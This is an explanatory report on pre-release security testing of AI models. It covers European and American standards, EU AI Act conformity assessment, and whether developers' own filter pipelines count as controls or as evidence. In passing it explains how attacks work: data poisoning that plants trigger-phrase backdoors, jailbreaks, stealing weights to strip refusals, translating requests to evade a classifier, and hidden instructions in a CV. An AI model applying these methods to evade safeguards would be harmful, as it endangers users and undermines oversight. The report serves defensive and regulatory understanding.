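# Security testing of AI models before release: standards, laws and the place of developers' own detection pipelines

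## What security testing and assurance mean for an AI model

Security testing of an AI model means examining it, usually before release, for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit and for abilities that a malicious user could use to harm other people. A model is a mathematical construct with numerical parameters, or weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on data until it produces useful text, code, images or predictions. Companies usually offer a model as part of an AI system, which also includes an interface, standing instructions, filters and connections to other software. Some security rules apply to the model and others to the whole system.

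Governments and standards bodies increasingly ask developers for such tests. Most developers also run a detection pipeline, an automated chain of filters, scanners and classifiers (programs that sort items into categories such as harmful and harmless) that finds and removes or blocks harmful data, model behaviour or requests. A pipeline is self-run if the model's developer designs, operates and assesses it. Lawmakers and standards writers use "security" to mean two different things, and whether a self-run pipeline can satisfy a security rule depends partly on which one the rule concerns.

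### Protecting the model, and protecting people from it

In cybersecurity, securing something means defending it against attackers. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity and the model as one of the things to defend. In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious examples in the training data to change how the model behaves. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase. Attackers can also target a finished model by stealing its weights, extracting information about its training data from its answers, or crafting inputs that cause it to make mistakes.

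*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes a simple case of poisoning. Publishers of training datasets sometimes distribute only a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and replace the pages with malicious content. A developer who then downloads the dataset may train on the attacker's text.

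Security can also mean protecting the public from what people do with a model. If a chatbot gives someone usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the answer endangers people even though nobody has tampered with the model or stolen anything, and a cybersecurity review of the company might find no fault. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) addresses risks of this kind. It is a set of draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The draft covers deliberate misuse, such as weapons development and cyber-attacks, but not accidents. It considers only marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what malicious people could already do without it.

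The British government has used "security" in both senses. Its 2024 *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* covered cyber security risks to AI and excluded those "that stem from AI". In February 2025, Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are harms that people do with AI.

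Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers both meanings. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose harms could spread widely. Their providers must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers, to find and reduce such risks. They must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the security measures in the accompanying code of practice are meant to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. In its draft Cyber AI Profile, NIST tries to avoid the ambiguity by using separate verbs: "secure" for protecting AI components, "thwart" for stopping attacks that others carry out with AI, and "defend" for using AI in an organisation's own cyber defence.

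Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose that safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, reveals accidental errors. But a forger can compute a new checksum for an altered message, so protecting against forgers requires a code that depends on a secret key. The comparison helps explain why a security test needs someone to act as the attacker. A model's good behaviour on ordinary questions is no evidence of how it will behave when someone is trying to make it fail.

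Both meanings of security cover deliberate acts, however, such as poisoning a dataset or asking a model how to make a nerve agent. They differ in their target. Poisoning is aimed at the model, while misuse is aimed at other people, with the model as the tool. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 classes malicious use as a safety issue, so the same filter against weapons questions can be a safety measure in one document and a security measure in another.

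The two kinds of protection overlap in practice, most visibly in the case of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Vassilev and colleagues list three goals of attackers (disrupting a model's service, corrupting its outputs and extracting private information) and add a fourth for generative AI, "misuse enablement", which means getting round the restrictions that the owner has placed on the model. A jailbreak is therefore an attack on the model for the purpose of misuse. Poisoning can serve the same purpose, because an attacker can plant a phrase that later works as a universal jailbreak. Stealing the weights can too, because whoever holds them can train the refusals out of the model and run it without the filters on the developer's servers. This is one reason the U.S. AI Safety Institute included protection against unauthorised access among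 its seven objectives for managing misuse.

Success at protecting a model's weights from theft is little evidence of success at preventing harmful answers, or the reverse. For example, a developer can secure its weights well and still release a model that answers dangerous questions about weapons.

### Tests, audits and who performs them

The vocabulary for checking products against rules is older than generative AI. Much of it comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). The standard starts from a requirement, which it defines as a stated need or expectation. Requirements can appear in regulations, which are binding law, or in standards, which are agreed technical rules that bind nobody until a law or contract makes them binding. In a standard, the verb distinguishes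 a requirement from a recommendation. Under ETSI's rules, developers "shall" test every model they release to operators or users, which is a requirement, and "should" use independent security testers, which is a recommendation.

A test determines one or more characteristics of an object by following a set procedure. For a chatbot, the procedure might be to send it 1,000 requests for malicious software and count how many it fulfils. Judging whether that number is acceptable is a separate step.

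An audit is broader. The auditor gathers relevant information about a product, process or management system and objectively evaluates how far it meets the requirements. An auditor of the chatbot's developer might check that the company ran its malware test on the version it released, recorded the failures and acted on them. The auditor might do this without sending the chatbot any requests.

Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether an object meets its requirements. Under the ISO/IEC scheme, assessors choose samples, carry out testing or an audit, review the results and make a decision. A favourable decision leads to an attestation, which is a formal statement that the object conforms. Surveillance then repeats parts of this work to keep the statement valid, which matters for AI models because developers update them often. The legal definition in the European Commission's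 *Article 3* text of the EU AI Act is narrower. It covers only the requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, so a general-purpose model can face legal duties to test without undergoing a "conformity assessment" in the Act's sense.

Who does the assessing matters as much as what they do:

- In a first-party assessment, the developer assesses its own model.
- In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the model, as a customer does.
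- In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the developer and has no user interest.

The ISO/IEC definitions count an outside consultant as a first party if the consultant works on the provider's behalf and under its control. A developer that hires an external red team (a group that plays the attacker) may therefore not get a third-party assessment, because independence means freedom from another's control or authority. The definitions also count regulators who protect the public as representatives of users. A government institute that tests a model before release is thus arguably closer to a second party than to a third, even though the developer has no control over it.

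The formal statements have different names too. A first-party attestation is a declaration, and a third-party attestation is a certification.

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to give detail to a law. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference, Article 40 of the EU AI Act gives a presumption of conformity to high-risk systems and general-purpose models that conform to the standard. This means the law presumes that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but only those requirements.

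All of this work is supposed to produce assurance, which is justified confidence that a requirement is met, backed by evidence that others can examine. A developer may be certain that its model is secure, and may be right, but its certainty gives no assurance to anyone who cannot see the grounds for it. One format for setting out those grounds is the safety case. *Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes safety cases as structured arguments, with supporting evidence, that a system is sufficiently safe in a specific deployment context. The context matters because evidence about a chatbot for schoolchildren may be worth little once a company connects the same model to its payment system.

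### A control and the evidence that it works

A control is a measure that reduces a risk. A filter that blocks requests for malicious software is a control, and a measurement of how many such requests get past the filter is evidence about the control. A working filter constantly produces figures, which can be mistaken for evidence of how well it works.

Suppose that a filter correctly blocks 900 harmful requests in a week. If users sent 1,000 harmful requests in that week, the filter missed 100 of them. If they sent 9,000, it missed 8,100. The quantity of interest is the miss rate, the share of harmful items that a detector fails to flag:

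miss rate = missed ÷ (missed + caught)

It is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second, but the filter's log is the same in both because it records only what the filter caught. To estimate what the filter missed, testers have to collect requests known independently of the filter to be harmful, run them through it and count the failures. They also need to test harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would catch every harmful one. This second test gives the false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter wrongly flags.

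The same software can serve as both a control and a measuring instrument. Vassilev and colleagues describe automated red-teaming in which one model generates attacks, the target model answers them, and a judge decides whether the answers are harmful. If a developer uses its own output filter as the judge, every harmful answer the filter misses is recorded as harmless, so the filter appears to miss nothing. Useful evidence has to come from a source that does not share the control's blind spots, such as human experts or a separately built classifier. These can be the developer's own, so good evidence about a control does not always require a third party, although a third party gives outsiders a reason to believe it.

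ETSI recommends that developers verify that the security controls specified for a system "have been built into" it, but a developer could pass that check with a filter that hardly works. ETSI also warns in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. A template safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, has separate headings for safety mitigations, security mitigations and "mitigation effectiveness".

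In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute described safeguards against misuse as often brittle. It said that models trained to refuse harmful requests would often comply if the user rephrased the request or added text to it. The institute also found few techniques for judging whether a safeguard was adequate under real-world conditions.

### Where a detection pipeline can sit, and what it can count as

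Developers can place the parts of a detection pipeline at four points:

- **Training data:** before training, filters search the data for poisoned or dangerous material and remove it.
- **The finished model:** before release, scanners examine the trained model for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.
- **Inputs and outputs:** while people use the model, classifiers screen their requests and its answers and block the harmful ones.
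- **User accounts:** over a longer period, the developer monitors each account for patterns of misuse and restricts or closes those that show them.

Screening and account monitoring act on live traffic, so testing them before release requires simulating users, including hostile ones.

The main question is whether a developer's own pipeline counts as the control, as the evidence, or as neither when a rule requires the developer to test or secure a model.

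Whether a developer's detection pipeline counts as a security control, as evidence from testing, or as neither can change from one clause to the next. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 15* text of the AI Act calls, where appropriate, for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning and similar attacks. A filter on training data is clearly a candidate for such a measure. The Act also contains a duty to conduct and document adversarial testing. Running a filter is not testing, but the records of a red-team exercise against the model and its filter could be part of the evidence. The article that sets this testing duty also requires cybersecurity protection for the model. A classifier that blocks weapons questions is neither a control nor evidence for that requirement, because it does not protect the weights from theft or show whether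 anything else does. Where a rule reserves the assessment for an independent body, the developer's own verdict on its pipeline cannot replace that body's assessment, and the pipeline is among the things the body examines.

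## Technical standards: what they tell developers to test

Laws on AI security often state a goal, such as adequate cybersecurity, and leave the method to technical standards. Two European documents cover the security testing of AI. One is EN 304 223, the baseline standard that ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. The other is a draft, prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). CEN, the European standards committee for general subjects, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, wrote the draft at the European Commission's request to support the cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems in Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

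### What "shall" and "should" commit a developer to

A developer that claims to conform to EN 304 223 has to meet every applicable provision that uses "shall". It can skip a provision that uses "should" and still conform, although a customer may ask why. ETSI does not allow "must" in its standards, except in quotations.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse EN 304 223 and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it, but this did not make it law. The Estonian catalogue entry for the ETSI standard lists no related directives or regulations.

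Part of the reason, according to Cadzow (2025) in *AI Security Standards*, was that the Commission had not invited ETSI to answer its request for AI Act standards. A developer that follows EN 304 223 therefore gets no presumption of conformity with the Act. Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee that wrote the standard, maintained that ETSI's work was "still valid to the AI Act" and that the standard's forerunner matched most of the Act's requirements. If so, following the standard is useful preparation, but the developer still has to show separately that it complies with the law.

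### The testing provisions in EN 304 223

The standard has 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to secure end of life (ETSI, 2026). Only one principle is about testing, but provisions under several others affect what developers test and when. The table lists the main provisions. A "system operator" is an organisation that builds a model into its own infrastructure or runs it there. A company that makes and runs a chatbot is both developer and system operator.

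| Provision | What the developer or operator does | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Checks and sanitises data and inputs, and does so again when revising a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning | shall |
| 5.2.3-3 | Re-runs evaluations on released models that it intends to use | shall |
| 5.2.4-2 | Documents the origin and use of public training data | shall |
| 5.2.5-1 | Tests every model, application and system in a security assessment before release | shall |
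| 5.2.5-2 | Tests the system before deployment (operator, with the developer's support) | shall |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Uses independent security testers with relevant skills | should |
| 5.2.5-3 | Shares test findings with operators | should |
| 5.2.5-4 | Evaluates whether outputs let people reverse-engineer the model or its training data | should |
| 5.4.1-2 | Treats a major update as a new model and tests it again | should |
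| 5.4.2-4 | Monitors performance for changes that could affect security | should |

The central duty, in 5.2.5-1, is for developers to ensure that whatever they release has "been tested as part of a security assessment process". ETSI does not specify which attacks to try, how many attempts to make or what result would be good enough. A developer that ran 50 well-known jailbreaks through its chatbot in an afternoon could say it had tested the system, and so could one that paid specialists to attack its chatbot for three months.

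Two other provisions narrow this freedom a little. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. This is the closest the standard comes to a pass mark, but ETSI does not define how much resistance is enough. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires them to analyse the threats to their systems. The analysis should cover data poisoning and two attacks on privacy: model inversion (inferring sensitive information about the training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in that data). A sensible developer would test for the threats it finds, although no provision explicitly links the analysis to testing.

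The provision on independent testers is only a "should", so a developer can do all its testing with its own staff and tools and still conform. ETSI does not define "independent", so it is unclear whether a separate team inside the company would count, although under the ISO/IEC definitions that team's work would be a first-party assessment.

The rule on reused models is stricter. Companies that build products on a model someone else trained must re-run evaluations on it under 5.2.3-3, but a company may be the only judge of a model it trained itself. Repeating the tests makes sense because the supplier's results may not apply to what the buyer has. If the supplier tested its model behind an input filter on its own servers, for example, a buyer who downloads only the weights doesn't get that filter.

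A test result applies to one version of a model, but provision 5.4.1-2 only recommends new testing after a major update. A developer could argue that 5.2.5-1 did not require a new test because the updated model was not a new release. It would be harder to argue that the update needed no new risk analysis if it changed a setting, because under 5.1.3-1.1 threat modelling shall address any security risks that arise when someone introduces or changes a setting. Raising the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request is such a change, so the developer has to consider the risks but does not necessarily have to measure the classifier's miss rate again. ETSI (2026) has published a separate specification, TS 104 008, on automated, continuing assessment of systems that change constantly.

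EN 304 223 contains very little about misuse. A jailbreak arguably fits ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack, which includes specially crafted inputs that lead to "unintended outcomes". But no provision requires developers to test whether a model will answer a plainly worded question about nerve agents. The closest is a recommendation to tell users which uses are prohibited. In its announcement, ETSI promised a further report, TR 104 159, applying the principles to generative AI and covering deepfakes, disinformation and copyright.

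### Poisoned data that the filter missed

Provision 5.2.4-2 covers training data from public sources, which attackers may have poisoned. ETSI warns that discovery of poisoned data is "likely to occur after training (if at all)", so the provision requires developers to document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how they use it in the model.

ETSI gives no detection rate to support the warning, so it is best read as the committee's expert judgement. The reasoning is still easy to follow, because a poisoned page does not have to look malicious. An attacker might plant a backdoor with ordinary text that contains an odd phrase, and a filter that searches for abuse or malicious code would not flag it.

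Filters are still useful despite this warning. ETSI requires developers to check and sanitise their data, and defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data or inputs to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. A filter on training data does this. ETSI also requires the records that a developer will need when the filter fails. If a filter catches 95 of 100 poisoned pages, its log covers those 95. The other five remain in the training data among millions of harmless pages, and the filter has classed them as harmless.

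The developer is then likely to learn about them from someone else. For example, an attacker might buy an expired web domain and replace its pages for one week in March, and a researcher might discover this in September. A developer that stored the address and download time of every page can check whether it collected the malicious version. If it stored only the addresses, it knows that it used the domain but not whether it downloaded the pages during that week. It could read the stored text, but the filter has already examined that text and found nothing wrong.

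The standard requires a general record of sources ("shall") but only recommends recording the details of each one. Under 5.2.4-2.1, the documentation "should include at a minimum" the source, such as the page's address, and the date and time of collection. A developer could therefore meet the requirement by noting that it used a particular public collection of web pages, and still be unable to tell whether a reported attack had affected its model.

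Good records help only if somebody discovers the attack, and ETSI allows for the possibility that nobody will. Finding the poisoned page does not repair the model, because training has already adjusted the weights. The developer may have to retrain the model without the page, or test whether the page had any effect. ETSI requires security updates "where possible" and contingency plans for when an update cannot solve the problem.

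A developer that relies on a filter still needs to keep records, even if the filter has a low miss rate, because without a record of its sources it would fail 5.2.4-2. A developer that kept good records but had no filter would fail 5.2.1-4.1.

### The draft standard for high-risk systems

The provisions of EN 304 223 follow the stages of an AI system's life cycle, while CEN and CENELEC organised much of prEN 18282 by type of attack. Under prEN 18282, a provider (the AI Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market) first describes the circumstances in which the system will operate. It then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and the risks that matter, chooses measures against them, tests the system and documents the work.

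Clause 10 covers the choice of measures for five kinds of problem:

- **Data poisoning:** an attacker manipulates the data.
- **Model poisoning:** an attacker manipulates a pre-trained component that the provider uses in training.
- **Adversarial attacks, or model evasion:** an attacker designs inputs that cause the model to make a mistake.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** an attacker extracts training data, model parameters or hidden instructions.
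- **Model flaws:** an attacker exploits weaknesses in the model itself.

Under each of these, the draft has the same headings, which follow the sequence in Article 15 of the AI Act: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Clause 10 ends with a separate heading for threats related to generative AI, including large language models.

A provider might try to prevent data poisoning by using only vetted suppliers, and to detect it by scanning the data for anomalies. If the scan found any, the provider could respond by stopping the training run, and resolve the problem by removing the data and training again. It could also limit what the finished system can do, so that any poison it had missed would cause less damage. CEN and CENELEC would call this last step "control", which they define as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of threats or attacks over time. This is narrower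 than the usual sense of any measure that reduces a risk.

A detection pipeline belongs mainly under "detect". The CEN and CENELEC definition covers measures to identify attacks or attempted attacks during training, deployment or operation, so it can include a training-data filter, a scan of the finished model and a classifier that screens users' requests. But detection is only one of the five headings, and a pipeline does not respond to an attack or resolve it if nobody acts on its alarms.

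The two standards also define poisoning differently. ETSI defines it as the introduction of malicious data into training datasets. CEN and CENELEC also include the poisoning of data that a system uses after training, such as documents a chatbot looks up to answer a question. An attacker could plant false instructions in one of those documents without touching the training data. A filter that runs only before training could address all poisoning as ETSI defines it, but it would not detect poisoned data that the system uses later.

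Clause 11 covers verification and testing. Its headings include testing for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, testing for exploitation of the model or algorithm, and "composite and red-team testing". Another heading, "life cycle triggers", presumably refers to events, such as an update, after which the provider has to test again. This list of tests is much more specific than the single sentence in 5.2.5-1 of the ETSI standard.

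One of the headings under adversarial testing is "attacker knowledge assumptions", and these can determine the result of a test. Suppose a classifier recognises dangerous requests in English but not in Welsh. Testers who know nothing about the classifier may send 1,000 requests in English and find that it misses very few, while testers who know its weakness will translate the same requests into Welsh and get nearly all of them through. The second test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Both miss rates are correct, but they are hard to interpret unless the provider states what it assumed about the attacker.

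Clause 11 of the draft ends with a section called "Acceptance criteria". CEN and CENELEC say in the draft's scope that it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, which would fill the biggest gap in EN 304 223. According to the table of contents, however, this section, the two before it and clause 12 all start on the same page. That leaves little room for numerical pass marks for each kind of attack, so providers will probably have to set many of these themselves.

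The introduction gives providers further freedom. CEN and CENELEC acknowledge that techniques are not equally mature for every type of system. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. They also say that the measures do not guarantee protection against all attacks. Both positions are realistic, given how quickly attacks change, but they mean that much will depend on how critically someone reads the provider's justification.

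### The public enquiry and what follows it

CEN and CENELEC submitted prEN 18282 to public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment, on 7 May 2026. This was more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 given in a catalogue entry for the draft. In Germany the comment period ended on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the edition of the draft from DIN, the national standards institute.

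As of early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the enquiry's result. *Artificial intelligence*, StandICT.eu's entry in an online register of standards, still has the draft number.

The result of the enquiry vote matters more than usual because CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure. A second, formal vote normally comes before publication. In October 2025, their technical boards allowed direct publication without this second vote if the enquiry vote was positive, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which follows the work on behalf of employees. CEN and CENELEC (2025) added that they would then address the comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Even if a national body persuaded everyone in July 2026 that the acceptance criteria were too vague, the first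 edition could still contain those criteria.

CEN and CENELEC defended the change as exceptional and temporary. They said it balanced timely delivery with inclusiveness, transparency and consensus, and that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders. They aimed to have the standards available in the last quarter of 2026, but the catalogue entry for prEN 18282 gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027.

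The standard will gain legal effect, in the form of a presumption of conformity, only when the EU's Official Journal cites it, not when it is published. Its catalogue entry marks it as "Not Harmonized". In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called on the Commission to ensure more openness from the organisations that write such standards.

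### British, American and international documents

EN 304 223 developed from the British government's voluntary Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security. The government consulted on the code in 2024, and ETSI turned the result into a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI (2025) published that specification in April 2025 and counted 72 separate items under the 13 principles. The European standard followed eight months later. In January 2026 WiredGov, a British public-sector news service, carried an article saying that the government would soon update its code to match the ETSI standard.

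ETSI has also been working on a companion document, TS 104 216, about assessing whether a system conforms to EN 304 223. A developer might expect to learn from it how much testing is enough. The standard cites it as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems, but the WiredGov article described it as still in development a month after the standard's adoption. In June 2026 it was not among the four documents shown on the committee's web page, ETSI's *TC SAI*. That is weak evidence that it was unfinished, since the page showed only a selection. Developers do not need TS 104 216 to conform, because ETSI lists it only as a helpful reference.

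The American documents are guidance rather than requirements. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, updated in 2025, helps testers decide what to test for and describe what they find, but it does not set a level of resistance that a model has to reach. ETSI lists the taxonomy as background for threat modelling but cites the 2023 edition, so a developer that followed the reference literally would use an older list of attacks. NIST issued drafts of its Cyber AI Profile and its guidelines on misuse, a subject that EN 304 223 largely leaves out.

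ISO and IEC have been preparing ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems. CEN and CENELEC based their definition of data poisoning on it, and cited it as a draft international standard in May 2026. ETSI's references include two finished ISO/IEC standards, but neither is a test of a model. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security. A developer could therefore be certified under ISO/IEC 27001 and still have a chatbot that is easy to jailbreak.

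### What the standards accept from a self-run pipeline

ETSI, CEN and CENELEC all accept a developer's own pipeline as a security measure. Filters on training data and users' requests fit ETSI's definition of sanitisation. Tools that watch for unusual behaviour fit ETSI's recommendations on monitoring and the definition of "detect" in prEN 18282. The pipeline can also be automated. Cadzow expected that AI "will need to police itself", and compared this with how software already protects other software.

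Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test whatever they release, so a developer releasing a chatbot with a filter in front of it has to test the two together.

The developer can still run these tests itself. An internal red team could attack the chatbot, record which requests got past the filter, and repeat the attacks after each major update. Together with a threat analysis and records of the training data, this would be respectable evidence under EN 304 223. It would also be useful for prEN 18282, especially if the team included adaptive attacks and recorded its assumptions about the attacker.

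Developers that supply models to others face some outside checking. Companies that use a model have to re-run evaluations, and operators have to test their systems before deploying them. ETSI also requires developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which lets outsiders report weaknesses but does not give them a right to inspect the pipeline.

A company that both builds and operates its own chatbot could meet every mandatory testing requirement in EN 304 223 without having anyone outside the company test the model or its filters. The draft standard for high-risk systems may not change this, because none of the headings in its testing clause mentions independent testers.

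## European law for high-risk systems: the developer declares its own conformity

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to protect it against attacks such as data poisoning and to show, before selling the system, that it has done so. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider makes this assessment itself and signs the result. These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws.

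### Which systems are high-risk

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes two groups of high-risk systems. One is AI systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or safety components of them, if the product's own safety law requires a third-party assessment. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only convenience, automation or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

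The other group is the uses listed in the eight points of Annex III of the Act. Point 1 covers biometrics, including recognizing faces at a distance and recognizing emotions. Points 2 to 8 include hiring and the administration of justice.

A provider can argue that a system in Annex III poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasons before release and register the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that this exception never covers systems that profile people, that is, use personal data to evaluate them or predict things about them. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but software that scores applicants would not.

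### What Article 15(5) requires

A high-risk system must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. One example is a job applicant who hides white text in a CV telling the software to rank it first. The requirement does not cover an employer who uses the same software to reject older applicants, because nobody has attacked the system.

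The European Commission's text of the article also requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the five AI-specific problems that prEN 18282 covers, from data poisoning to model flaws.

The law therefore lists detection among its measures, and a provider can cite its detection pipeline as a direct response to Article 15(5). However, the words "where appropriate" are open to interpretation. A company that trains only on records its own staff created might decide that it does not need a poisoning filter, though it would have to defend that decision if an authority asked.

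Lawmakers did not define how much resilience is enough. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but this list does not name cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) said these provisions had received little attention and identified legal challenges and shortcomings in them.

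Article 9 makes the duty somewhat more concrete by requiring providers to test their systems before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. A provider might decide, for example, that its filter may miss at most 10% of the poisoned records in a test. Setting the threshold first prevents the provider from finding a miss rate of 30% and then declaring it acceptable, but the provider can still choose a lenient threshold at the start.

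### The routes through Article 43

Article 43 determines who assesses a system before it goes on the market. It has separate rules for most listed uses, for biometrics and for regulated products (European Commission, *Article 43*).

**Most listed uses.** Providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III use the procedure in Annex VI, called internal control. A guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces its three steps:

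1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written policies and procedures, meets the requirements of Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements.
3. It verifies that its design and development process, and its plans for monitoring the system after release, match that documentation.

This is a first-party assessment, in which the provider reviews its own documentation of its work and no outside body takes part. The three steps do not include any new attacks on the system, so the quality of the assessment depends heavily on the tests the provider has already done under Article 9.

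A provider of a biometric system can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess conformity. This choice is available only if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied a standard only in part, it has to use a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority (the public body that checks products on sale) acts as the notified body.

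According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* text, the notified body assessing a system examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs this. It can require more evidence or further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

The notified body can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits and can test the system again.

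A notified body could therefore plant its own poisoned records in a copy of the training data and count how many the provider's filter caught. Annex VII does not specifically require this, and a notified body that found the provider's tests adequate could choose not to run its own.

**Regulated products.** The maker of a smart insulin pump, one of AESIA's examples, follows the assessment procedure in medical-device law, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. It can do so only if it has also followed harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

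The Omnibus removed machinery from this route. The Commission now has to write corresponding AI requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Whichever route a provider takes, it needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is either a change that affects compliance and was not planned in the first assessment, or a change in the system's intended purpose. Replacing a data filter and retraining the model could qualify. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider described in advance do not count.

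The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the uses in points 2 to 8. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Sending every hiring tool to a notified body would bring in an outside assessor but could create a long queue if there are too few qualified assessors.

### What the provider signs, and who can check it

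The provider must write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. It must show that the system meets the requirements and give authorities enough information to judge this themselves. Small companies can use a simplified form. The quality management documents must cover testing procedures and data management, which under Article 17 explicitly includes "data filtration".

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements. It also adds the CE marking, the sign that manufacturers put on products sold in the EU, and registers the system where the Act requires this. AESIA describes the marking as an indicator of conformity but "not a test". It also stresses that the provider remains responsible even if another company designed or produced the system. A provider that buys its data filter from a specialist is therefore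 still responsible for what the filter misses.

Outside checks of a system under internal control come mainly after release:

- **National authorities** can make a reasoned request for the provider to demonstrate conformity. The provider has to keep its documents available to them for 10 years, and any system logs under its control for at least six months.
- **The AI Office**, part of the Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model underneath. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and appoint independent experts.
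- **Bodies that protect fundamental rights**, such as equality regulators, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work.
- **People affected by a system** can complain to the authority.

Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online summary of the Act. Fines for misleading information can reach €7.5 million or 1%. These fines give providers a reason to assess themselves honestly, but a weaker one if authorities rarely check.

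### How presumption of conformity works

A presumption of conformity affects who has to make the case when an authority doubts a system's security. If the Official Journal cited a harmonised standard covering all of Article 15(5) and a provider followed it completely, the authority would have to explain what was wrong with the system's security. Without the presumption, the provider has to explain why its own methods are good enough.

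Following that standard would not help the provider show that its training data were representative, however, because that is a separate requirement.

In the Omnibus, lawmakers gave the delay in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and prEN 18282 was still a draft in early December 2026. Providers can comply without a standard, but Article 17 then requires them to document how else they ensure compliance. A provider might describe its filter, its red-team exercises and why it thinks these are sufficient.

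VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a German technical association, points out that providers of biometric systems have to use a notified body while standards are missing. A provider of hiring software, however, still uses internal control, with no official benchmark for its security and no outside assessor.

The Commission could fill the gap with common specifications, which give the same presumption. It can do this if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline, but only if it also expects no reference to a suitable standard to appear in the Journal within a reasonable period. A provider that did not follow the specifications would have to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

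### Two routes through other cybersecurity laws

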